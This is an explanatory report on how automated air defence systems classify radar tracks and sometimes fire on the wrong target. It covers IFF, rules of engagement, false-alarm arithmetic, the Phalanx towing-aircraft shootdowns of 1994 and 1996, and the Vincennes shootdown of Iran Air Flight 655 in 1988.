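# How automated defences misidentify targets and fire on them, and what has reduced such errors

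## How a defence system decides that something is a threat

An air defence system uses radars, computers and weapons to detect and shoot down aircraft, missiles and drones. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), at least 89 states operate such systems. They range from warship guns that fire at missiles in the last seconds before impact to land batteries whose missiles reach targets many kilometres away. During the Cold War, computers took over much of the aiming because supersonic aircraft and faster missiles left human gunners too little time to do it. Today software usually sorts the objects that a radar detects and recommends which of them to attack. In some settings it also fires without human approval.

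The sorting sometimes goes wrong. In 1988 a US cruiser shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. US Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British and an American military aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. Such cases often involve coarse classification, in which the system or its crew sorts objects into so few categories, by so few features, that harmless and hostile objects can fall into the same one. The opposite error, treating a real attack as harmless and letting it through, also kills people, and fear of it drives many of the decisions described below.

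### From radar echo to track

Take a single echo that a search radar picks up at long range. At first the system has little more than a distance and a direction. Software compares the echo with those from later sweeps, and if they line up like the path of one moving object it opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, height and course. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual of US military doctrine, makes the same distinction: a detection becomes a track only after a computer or a human operator has evaluated it. (A newer edition came out in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes that it altered the definition of combat identification by one word.)

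Even at this stage, electromagnetic interference can produce a track where there is no object, and the error may not be detectable from the track's data alone. A second radar covering the same area of sky from another location might help detect it.

Units share their tracks over data links, and the combined display of all tracks and identities is called the air picture. Ideally, every unit sees the same picture, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn in their manual that identification data may differ between units because their equipment handles link messages differently and their displays vary. They suggest that planners consider using fewer identity symbols, which should reduce confusion between units but also makes the categories less specific.

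### What it is and whose it is

The next two steps are classification, which determines what kind of object the track is (such as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a drone), and identification, which determines whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the Patriot system, Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the radar detects and classifies the object, while humans identify it by adding outside information and context.

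A defence system classifies objects mostly by their motion. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, while a helicopter flies low and slowly, and software can compare an object's track with stored profiles of such motion. These profiles overlap, so an aircraft descending fast towards a radar site may match the profile of an incoming missile. Small drones are even harder to tell apart, because a friendly drone can be the same model as an enemy one.

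It is even harder to tell from an object's motion who owns it, so identification needs other evidence. The best-known source is identification friend or foe (IFF). The defender sends a coded radio question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the right reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, the pilot may have switched it off, the codes may be out of date, or the defender's own equipment may be faulty. Many small military drones carry no transponder. A reply can also come from the wrong aircraft. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, an Iranian military aircraft standing on a runway answered a query meant for Flight 655.

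American planners knew that the method had weak points. In November 2001 a Pentagon requirements council told the services to strengthen their procedures for Mode 4, then the encrypted military form of IFF. The resulting handbook, the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), appeared three months before the invasion of Iraq.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff count IFF as one form of positive identification, along with visual recognition, point of origin and an authenticated voice report that matches a radar contact. Without positive identification, units use procedural identification, which relies on friendly aircraft following traffic rules that set their routes, heights and times. A crew assumes that a track that follows the rules is friendly, and may assume that one that breaks them is hostile unless positive evidence suggests otherwise.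 The weakness is that a friendly pilot who is lost, late, badly briefed or flying a damaged aircraft breaks the rules just as an attacker would. A related shortcut, formation assessment, assigns the identity of one aircraft to others flying near it. The Joint Chiefs' manual calls this "guilt by association" and warns that it raises the risk of both shooting friends and protecting enemies.

Flight plans are also part of the outside context. A schedule can show where an airliner should be at a given minute, provided that the unit has received it, the aircraft left on time and the operator has time to check. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to keep their air defence plans and rules of engagement consistent about aircraft in international air corridors. Civil aircraft, including an adversary's, may use these corridors until the responsible authority closes them.

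Aegis warships, Patriot batteries and aircraft carriers all have automatic identification, which relieves an overloaded crew of some of this work. The same manual lists the possible results of automatic identification as mistaken identity, friendly fire (fire that hits one's own or allied forces), attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy.

### Threat ranking and intent

A crew facing many tracks has to choose which to deal with first. The computer can use distance, speed and course to rank them by how soon each could reach something worth defending, and it can check whether a track lies inside the zone the unit is responsible for. Because the ranking uses only geometry, an airliner on approach to an airport beside a military base will rank high.

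The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* describes three levels of combat identification: whether an object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and what its intent is. No sensor measures intent directly, so people infer it from behaviour, intelligence reports and the political situation. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a model text written for any nation's forces, gives examples of behaviour that may indicate hostile intent, including taking up an attack profile, closing to weapon-release range and illuminating the defender with radar. The handbook adds that no checklist can settle the question.

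They also suggest ways to test intent when time allows. A ship can query the aircraft by radio, warn it, fire warning shots, or change its own course and see whether the track turns to follow. Changing course is a good test because a passing airliner has no reason to turn. Radio calls are less reliable. The handbook treats failure to respond as a possible sign of hostile intent, but the pilot may not have heard the call.

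### The decision to fire, and the chance to stop

Most larger systems have two modes for firing on a ranked track. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot and fires only if a person approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted, unsure or a few seconds late, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but shoots in automatic mode. Patriot's automatic mode came from a system built to stop nuclear missiles. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement software "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Ambiguous cases are left to the operators, who may not have the time or skill to resolve them.

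The modes are less distinct than they sound. Bode and Watts use a scale with five levels of human control. At the first, a person deliberates about a specific target before attacking. At the second, a person picks a target from the program's list; at the third, the program chooses and a person must approve; at the fourth, a person has a limited time to veto the choice; and at the fifth, the program attacks with no one involved. They argue that when a system works at machine speed, approval can become little more than a veto in practice. A person with ten seconds and no independent information has little basis for judging the program's choice, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes approval more likely.

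How a track is classified can also determine how much human checking it gets. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a US Army manual written after the Iraq shootdowns lets Patriot crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars), crews may use either mode and typically use automatic. This is reasonable because a ballistic missile leaves almost no time to respond. But if the software mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic or anti-radiation missile, the aircraft then gets the least human scrutiny.

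Operators of some systems can abort a missile in flight. US doctrine has two orders for halting an engagement. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in the air continue to their target. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that requires the crew to prevent those missiles from intercepting, if technically possible. An abort helps only if new evidence arrives during the flight, which may last only seconds.

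### Rules of engagement and who may give the order

Rules of engagement are orders that say when, at what and on whose authority a unit may fire. For air defence their most consequential job is to settle what happens to the unknowns. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe three standard settings:

| Setting | What a unit may fire on | Treatment of an unknown track |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | May be attacked |
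| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Only what the unit has identified as hostile | Left alone until evidence of hostility appears |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order | Left alone, with those two exceptions |

An aircraft with a dead transponder is a permitted target under the first setting but not under the second. All three settings allow self-defence, which the U.S. Air Force describes as a right inherent in every set of rules and every weapon control procedure. This exception is large because a crew that believes a missile is coming at its own position may fire despite strict rules about unknown aircraft, and that belief can rest on a wrong classification.

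Rules can also specify the evidence needed to identify a target. Cole and colleagues offer sample rules that let a commander require identification by eye, by eye plus another means, or by a set number of means from a list. The list includes IFF, thermal imaging, intercepted electronic signals, the track's origin and behaviour, and how closely it follows a known flight path.

Engagement authority, the right to order fire, may rest with the crew or with a higher headquarters. Under centralized control, as US doctrine calls it, a battery must ask permission to fire on each track, which reduces the chance of hitting friendly aircraft. Under decentralized control, headquarters monitors the battery and intervenes only in exceptional cases, so the battery can fire as soon as a target comes within range. A unit that has lost all contact with its headquarters acts on its own under the last rules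 it received. Authority often varies with the type of target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, a sector commander or someone higher decides whether to fire on aircraft, while individual batteries may fire at ballistic missiles, so a track's classification again determines who reviews it before the battery fires.

One reason for keeping authority at a high level of command is to prevent escalation, which means moving from watching or warning to using force, and any widening of the conflict that follows. A headquarters may understand better than a battery crew, which sees only its own patch of sky, what a mistaken shot at a neutral state's aircraft would lead to. The Joint Chiefs give preventing inadvertent escalation by a lower command as a reason to withhold the authority. The U.S. Air Force, however, argues that airmen who grow used to waiting for approval may hesitate when they should act,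 and that rules that are too tight can expose friendly forces to unnecessary risk.

### Why most alarms can be false

A defence system can mistake a harmless object for a threat, which is a false alarm, or a threat for a harmless object, which is a miss. Even when a classifier is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false.

Suppose a system follows 10,010 tracks, of which 10 are hostile and 10,000 are harmless. Its classifier flags 99% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag 9.9 hostile tracks and 100 harmless ones, so a track flagged to an operator is a real threat about 9% of the time (9.9 out of 109.9). Most flags are false even though the classifier performs as specified, because there are so many harmless tracks that 1% of them outnumber all the hostile ones.

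If a second, independent check passes 95% of hostile tracks and 5% of harmless ones, about 9.4 hostile and 5 harmless tracks remain flagged, and the share of real threats among them rises to 65%. However, the two checks together miss about 6% of the hostile tracks, up from 1% with the first check alone.

This result depends on the two checks failing independently. Suppose that half of the 100 false alarms have a cause that also makes the second check fail, as a dead transponder might if both checks rely on IFF. Those 50 all pass, along with 5% of the other 50, and real threats make up only 15% of what passes both checks. If the second check fails whenever the first does, it removes none of the false alarms.

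| Tracks remaining | Hostile | Harmless | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After the classifier | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| After an independent second check | 9.4 | 5 | 65% |
| After a second check fooled by half of the same false alarms | 9.4 | 52.5 | 15% |
| After a second check that repeats the first one's answers | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |

Rules that require two or three means of identification are weaker safeguards than they appear when those means share a source. Track behaviour and flight-path correlation are separate entries on the Sanremo list, but both may come from the same radar's record of one object. A human supervisor who reads the classifier's label off a screen and agrees with it has not added a second check.

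The real ratio of friendly to enemy objects can be more lopsided than in the invented example. A Defense Science Board task force (a panel of Pentagon advisers), cited by Brookings, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1. The comparison is rough because sorties and tracks are different units, but at that ratio about 2% of the invented classifier's alarms would be right.

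### When firing looks justified

How sure should a defender be before firing? Let *p* be the probability that the track is a threat, C_F the cost of a wrong shot and C_M the cost of a miss. Assume for simplicity that a shot always hits. Firing goes wrong only if the track is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. Holding fire goes wrong only if the track is a threat, so its expected cost is *p* × C_M. Firing has the lower expected cost when

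*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_F

which rearranges to

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the defender considers a miss 19 times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold falls to 1/20, or 5%. The classifier's alarms in the example are right 9% of the time, which is above 5%, so this defender should fire on every alarm, even though 91% of the targets are harmless. If one wrong shot counts as one unit of harm, never firing lets 10 attackers through and does 190 units of harm, while firing on every alarm does about 102, nearly all of it to harmless aircraft.

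The second check changes which tracks the defender fires on, even though the defender still weighs a miss against a mistaken shot in the same way. A track that passes both checks is hostile 65% of the time, while one that fails the second is hostile only about 0.5% of the time, far below the threshold for firing. The defender now fires on about 14 tracks instead of 110 and hits 5 harmless ones instead of 100. The total penalty drops to roughly 16.

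Poor information has the opposite effect. Suppose a defender's sensors cannot tell hostile tracks from harmless ones, and after a warning of imminent attack the defender believes that one track in ten is hostile. Every track then has a 10% chance of being a threat, which is above the 5% threshold, so under the formula the defender should fire on all of them. Poor information, a high estimate of the danger and a great fear of missing a real threat are enough to produce this result, even if nobody is reckless or indifferent to civilian life.

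A crew that overestimates the danger will also trust the classifier's alarms too much. If it expects one track in ten to be hostile, it will take an alarm to be right 92% of the time. If the true proportion is one in a thousand, as in the example, an alarm is right only 9% of the time.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff use a version of this reasoning in their military doctrine, writing that a commander balances confidence in an identification against the risk of getting it wrong. In a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that may carry weapons of mass destruction, commanders may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire so that none of them reaches its target.

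The formula has serious limits as a guide to conduct. It puts the deaths of an airliner's passengers and the loss of a warship on one scale, and it doesn't specify who sets the values. A crew that expects to die if it misses will set C_M very high, while much of C_F, including any war that follows, falls on people elsewhere. This is a fair argument for headquarters to set the threshold in advance through rules of engagement. The law also requires more than a favourable ratio. According to Cole and colleagues, self-defence against an attack that has not yet begun requires a reasonable belief, based on all the facts known at the time, that the attack is imminent, and it is hard to see how a 9% chance could meet that standard.

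The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A defender who has a minute can query the aircraft, alter course or check another radar, and each of these may provide the kind of independent check that raised the figure in the example from 9% to 65%. Cole and colleagues write that a principal purpose of using force in graduated steps is to create time and space. If a second check would take longer than the time between detection and impact, the crew has to decide on the first alarm alone.

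## Ship guns that choose and fire on targets automatically

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In 1980 the carrier USS Coral Sea became the first ship with a full installation, and the US Navy and 15 others have used the gun. Its six rotating barrels fire 50 rounds a second in early versions and 75 in later ones. The gun, its radars and its computer share one mounting that needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it can keep firing after other systems have failed. The computer selects targets using only the gun's own radar data, without IFF, flight schedules or reports from other ships.

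### How the gun selects a target

A search radar measures each object's distance, direction, height, speed and course. The computer then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship given its current course and speed, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. Operators can adjust both limits.

If an object passes all three tests, the mounting turns towards it. At about 4.5 nautical miles (8 km), a second radar with a much narrower view takes over tracking. At about one nautical mile (2 km), the gun opens fire or, in semi-automatic mode, recommends firing. The tracking radar follows both the outgoing rounds and the target, and the computer shifts the aim until the rounds meet the target.

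The system sorts objects into only two categories, those that could hit the ship and everything else, and does not check whose they are. A friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at 300 knots can pass all three tests. In trials aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps, the gun picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. That was a demanding test of the radar, but it shows little about how the gun treats aircraft approaching at several hundred knots, because islands are stationary.

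Designers accepted such crude tests because the gun has so little time to react. An Iraqi Silkworm missile fired at allied ships in 1991 flew at 605 knots, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*. At that speed, a missile covers the last 4.5 nautical miles in 27 seconds and the last nautical mile in 6 seconds. A missile twice as fast would cover those distances in 13 seconds and 3 seconds. On its quickest setting, the gun can fire two seconds after it detects a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

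A ship can be hit before its gun is ready to fire, as happened to the frigate USS Stark in May 1987. An Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the ship, and 37 sailors died. The captain said he had no warning until a lookout saw the first missile (*No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Los Angeles Times). The crew normally kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual mode and were switching it to automatic when the missile struck. In a later case, Altman (2024) reported in *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* that a Phalanx shot down a missile near a destroyer in the Red Sea.

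A person can do little to identify a target in six seconds, so the important decision comes earlier, when someone turns on automatic mode. That decision covers every object that flies towards the ship until someone turns the mode off. This puts the gun at or near the fully autonomous end of Bode and Watts's scale.

### A burst at decoys, 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. Missouri launched chaff, clouds of thin metal strips that reflect radar and draw missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit Missouri. They had lost most of their energy, and all but one bounced off. That round went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth, injuring no one.

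The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* calls this a malfunction but does not explain what failed. The incident is puzzling because drifting chaff should be slower than the minimum speed. The crew may have set that limit too low, the radar may have measured the speed wrongly, or the software may have had a fault. *TAB H* lists a 1998 interview with Missouri's former executive officer and a 1991 press release as its sources, but no technical inquiry, and it does not name the person who put the gun in automatic mode.

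Accounts also differ on what the ships were defending against. The Pentagon says the burst came during a real attack, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down a Silkworm missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. It says Iraqi troops blew up an oil well. Another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned of a probable missile, so Missouri launched chaff. The chaff came down between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun, already in automatic mode, locked on to it. TWZ also says that the missile in the morning attack had stayed outside the range of Jarrett's gun.

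The Navy's history of Jarrett describes the morning attack in detail without mentioning a Phalanx burst. This fits the afternoon version but is weak support for it, since the history leaves out the incident altogether. If TWZ has the order of events right, there was no missile, and the gun fired on a defensive measure that had been taken because a lookout was mistaken about smoke.

### Two aircraft towing targets, 1994 and 1996

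In both of the other incidents, a Phalanx shot down an aircraft that was towing a practice target. In this kind of exercise, the aircraft flies over the ship with the target far behind it on a cable. Because the aircraft is on the same course as the target and at the same speed, it passes the gun's three tests, and it comes within range first. Once it has flown over the ship, it is moving away, so it fails the first test and the gun stops treating it as a target. The exercise is safe only if the gun cannot fire before then. In war, most objects that pass the tests may well be missiles, but in this exercise the first object to pass them on every run is a crewed aircraft.

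On 17 September 1994 the Taiwanese frigate Cheng Kung was rehearsing for an annual exercise off Taiwan's east coast. A contractor's Learjet approached at 250 knots and 1,200 feet, with the target about 900 feet lower. The gun fired 3.9 seconds too early, when the jet was still about 500 metres short of the safe zone, and all four people on board died.

Taiwan's defence ministry set up an investigation team, which attributed the shootdown to a series of human errors. Normally the crew enables the gun only after the pilot reports that the aircraft is overhead and the ship's controller answers that the ship is cleared to fire. The two sides had already departed from this wording the day before. On the day of the shootdown, the controller told the pilot to prepare for the overhead point, and the pilot replied that he was ready, though he had not yet reached it. The weapons officer misunderstood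 the reply and enabled the gun.

The captain had ordered automatic mode because he feared that the crew would not be able to fire in time. The tow cable left them even less time, because the contractor had shortened it to 10,000 feet, from the usual 13,000 to 15,000, so that the aircraft could turn away from mountains close to the shore. At 250 knots, that put the target about 24 seconds behind the aircraft instead of 31 to 36.

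Several people could have noticed that the gun was following the wrong object, but the short-handed ship had given them other work or no post at all:

- The captain had posted no lookout to watch the aircraft, which the investigators considered the most serious error.
- The tactical action officer, who should also have kept track of it, was relaying messages between the bridge and the combat information centre.
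- The missile officer should have checked the target on the gun's radar before it fired, but was on the bridge helping with navigation.
- The weapons officer had told the crew to report only the target's track and leave out the aircraft's, so he could not be sure which one the gun had locked on to.

The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, added that a consultant from the manufacturer had increased the gun's radar detection range that day at the navy's request. Its censure also criticises the crew for resorting to manual control, which seems to contradict the finding that the gun was in automatic mode. Both may be true if the crew enabled the gun by hand and it then fired by itself.

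Less than two years later, on 4 June 1996, much the same mistake occurred aboard the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during a multinational exercise west of Hawaii. A US Navy A-6E attack aircraft approached from the left at 700 feet and 340 knots, towing a target about six feet long, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns hit the aircraft. Both aviators ejected, and Yugiri's crew picked them up within minutes.

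Suspicion first fell on the gun. Japanese officials said its programming was supposed to prevent it from shooting down the aircraft, The Virginian-Pilot reported the next day. The three selection tests could not have prevented this, because the aircraft, like the target, was closing on the ship. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that in October the Japanese inquiry instead blamed the gunnery officer, who had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain, who had not noticed the mistake.

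The reported findings do not show whether the gun was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. If it was semi-automatic, the officer approved a shot at an object he wrongly believed was the target. If it was automatic, he enabled the gun too soon. Either way, the gun fired because he gave an order at the wrong moment, and it could have hit the aircraft without any software fault.

Officials disagreed about the length of the tow cable. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) reports that a Japanese defence official put it at 100 yards, though the usual distance is up to three miles. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft. The difference matters for judging the gunnery officer, because at 340 knots the crew would have had roughly 25 seconds between the aircraft and the target with 2.5 miles of cable, but only about half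 a second with 100 yards. No order could have been safe with the shorter cable, so the inquiry's conclusion makes sense only if the cable was long.

Only the 1991 case looks like misclassification in the ordinary sense, because the gun fired at something its tests should have rejected. In 1994 and 1996 the aircraft did fit the category "approaching object that could hit the ship". The crews were supposed to make up for what the category left out by keeping the gun from firing until the aircraft had passed.

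### Safeguards and what is known of their effect

The simplest safeguard is to leave automatic mode off until someone reports a threat. During the morning attack in 1991, Missouri's crew kept the ship's four guns on standby and switched them to automatic when the Silkworm approached. According to TWZ, none of them fired. But this safeguard depends on a timely and accurate warning. The warning on the Stark came too late, and the one on the afternoon of the 1991 attack was false, according to TWZ.

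A second safeguard is a hold-fire control, which lets an operator stop the gun. Cheng Kung had a remote panel with a disengage button in its combat information centre, but the crew was not using the panel, so the captain could not press the button. Such a control is most useful before firing starts, because the gun fires at least 50 rounds a second. The crew may have had time to stop the gun before it fired. On the gun's usual figures, an aircraft at 250 knots takes about 50 seconds to fly from where the second radar takes over to where firing starts. An officer watching that radar might have seen that it was following the Learjet.

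Ships also block the gun from firing in directions where it would hit their own masts and superstructure. These blocked sectors stay fixed while other ships move. In October 1989 a Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a practice drone and then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea. The rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. A blocked sector would have to move with a nearby ship to protect it, and the gun could not fire at missiles coming from that side. Blocking a compass direction to protect a towing aircraft would also stop the gun from firing at a target on the same path. A limit on the gun's elevation might protect the aircraft and still allow fire at the target, because at two kilometres the Learjet would have been about 11 degrees above the horizon and its target only 3.

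The remaining safeguards are exercise procedures: a fixed exchange of words on the radio, a lookout, a long enough tow cable, and an officer checking the gun's radar. Taiwan's navy already had such rules in 1994, and the inquiry mostly described how the crew had failed to follow them. Courts-martial put three officers on probation. It is unclear whether the Japanese navy knew of the Taiwanese findings before its own crew fired too early.

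After the Yugiri incident, American and Japanese officials stopped the ships' use of live ammunition until the investigation was over, which temporarily removed the danger. Later versions of the Phalanx carry infrared and electro-optical cameras that point where the gun points. Their main purpose was to help the gun hit small boats and other surface targets, but according to TWZ, they also let an operator identify an object by eye. This adds information that the radar cannot supply, provided that someone looks at the picture before the gun fires. TWZ gives no count of mistaken shots before and after the change, and such shots are so rare that an improvement would be hard to detect.

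## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

Phalanx protects a single ship over the last mile or so. Aegis, the combat system on many of the US Navy's larger warships, defends a whole group of ships at much longer range. It combines a powerful radar, computers that maintain the tracks, guided missiles, and a data link through which ships share their air picture. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board, although the ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off.

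The cruiser also recorded its radar and computer data on tape. A team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony, almost second by second, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised that capability. The crew made that judgement in the combat information centre, a dark room full of consoles, where the captain and his senior officers sat in front of four screens, each 42 inches square. These showed the position, course, speed and label of every track. They could not show height as it changed, so an operator had to select an aircraft's track and read the figures on a small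 display at his console.

### The attack on USS Stark

The rules that governed Vincennes were shaped in large part by an earlier attack on another American ship, the frigate USS Stark. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) recounts that Stark was patrolling the Gulf on the evening of 17 May 1987 when an American radar aircraft told it about an Iraqi fighter. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and its jets often flew over these waters to attack tankers. Stark did not shoot, the fighter attacked it, and 37 sailors died. The crew had identified the aircraft correctly but misjudged what its pilot would do. Fogarty's team calls the attack "erroneous", so the pilot had apparently misidentified his target.

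After the attack, the Navy removed Stark's captain from command, and American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. According to Crowe, the new rules stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their ships. A supplementary order for the force said, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The rules still required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and firing on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent.

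The same order described a suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that it would probably come from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until the last moment. That left an innocent aircraft with few ways to show that it was harmless. Crowe later made a similar argument about Flight 655, saying that an attacker might well fly in an airline corridor and might send a civilian transponder code or none at all. If a crew expects attackers to look like airliners, an aircraft's resemblance to an airliner does little to lower the crew's estimate of the danger.

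A further instruction required ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Airliners leaving Iranian airports therefore started in the same category as fighters and stayed there until someone found a reason to reclassify them.

### From take-off to impact

Airlines and the Iranian air force share the airport at Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian side of the strait. Iranian F-4 fighters had flown from it on 18 April 1988, during a day of fighting with the US Navy. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 there, and American intelligence warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. The F-14 is an air-combat fighter, and Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the Navy, that no intelligence showed Iran had fitted its F-14s with missiles against surface targets, though analysts considered it possible.

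Early on 3 July, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw 13 armed boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard near merchant ships. At 9:15, Bahrain time, one group of boats fired at a helicopter belonging to the cruiser Vincennes. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser north at high speed with the frigate, and both ships entered Iranian territorial waters. They opened fire on the boats at 9:43, four minutes before the airliner took off.

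- **9:47.** Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, leaves 27 minutes late. Vincennes's radar picks it up 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy".
- **9:49.** The cruiser begins to send radio warnings.
- **9:50.** The identification supervisor announces a military IFF reply that the ship's intelligence associates with Iranian F-14s. The forward gun jams, and the ship turns so hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun that books and equipment fall from the desks.
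- **9:51.** Rogers's chief adviser on air defence tells the task force commander in Bahrain that an F-14 is closing and that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away. The commander agrees but tells the ship to warn it first.
- **9:52.** The aircraft passes 20 miles. Rogers holds fire, and the crew gets an order to point a missile-guidance radar at it.
- **9:53.** Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, begins reporting that the aircraft is losing height.
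- **9:54.** Rogers turns the firing key at five seconds past the minute. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later and reach the airliner after another 21 seconds, eight miles from the ship.

The F-14 label came from an IFF reply that the airliner almost certainly never sent. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with the military mode in question, and the ship's main computer recorded only a civilian code, 6760, from Flight 655. Fogarty traced the error to the supervisor's IFF equipment, which received replies from a small area that did not move with the selected aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship on his screen while the equipment was still set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas.

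A military aircraft on the ground there could then have sent the reply. Atmospheric conditions that morning trapped radio waves near the surface, so they travelled unusually far. Fogarty's team did not identify the aircraft that answered, so this is an inference, but it fits the equipment's setting, the weather and the absence of the reply from the main computer. The tactical information coordinator questioned the aircraft again after the announcement and got only a civilian reply. By then another operator had tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen.

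The crew had two chances to correct the label in the next minute or so. They had airline schedules, but the supervisor had not found the flight when he checked his as the aircraft first appeared. Cox attributes this to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. An officer standing behind Rogers also called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the warning led to no further action.

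The task force commander did not provide an independent check either. He had no usable live data from the ship, so he based his agreement on what its crew had told him.

### The unanswered warnings

Fogarty counts five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, while Cox counts seven and three. The task force had already briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. By either count, more than half of the warnings were therefore nearly useless for telling whether the aircraft was an airliner.

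The pilot, Mohsen Rezaian, could have received the others, but he was climbing out of a busy airport and talking to air traffic controllers, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Even if he was, the wording was little help, because the ship addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course, speed and height, and several times called it an Iranian fighter or an F-14. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* says the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, that only one of the calls was unmistakably addressed to Flight 655. The frigate USS Sides made that call about 40 seconds before the launch.

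Vincennes could not easily call the airport's controllers because American ships in the Gulf had only one radio for civilian frequencies. They kept it on the distress channel, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, less than a month before the shootdown, a British Airways flight landing at Dubai nearly hit another airliner after making a turn ordered by the frigate USS Halyburton. The episode led to a formal protest and an American apology.

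### Climbing or descending?

The radar data show a continuous climb. Several members of the crew remembered a dive.

| Distance from Vincennes | Height recorded by the ship | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, then losing height |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 miles | 12,370 feet | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
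| Impact (8 miles) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet, at 6 miles |

The recollections come from different people and do not form one consistent path. The identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445 knots, but the ship recorded about 380.

Some of the crew may have been remembering what they saw after the missiles hit. One controller clearly remembered a height of 7,800 feet at six miles, and Fogarty noticed that the wreckage fell through that height 33 seconds after the impact. This cannot explain every account of a descent, because Rogers and others testified that they heard it reported before he turned the key. Those reports went over an internal voice circuit that is not on the investigators' list of recorded channels, so nobody can play them back. The investigators also could not extract the data showing what the captain and his senior officers had selected on their consoles.

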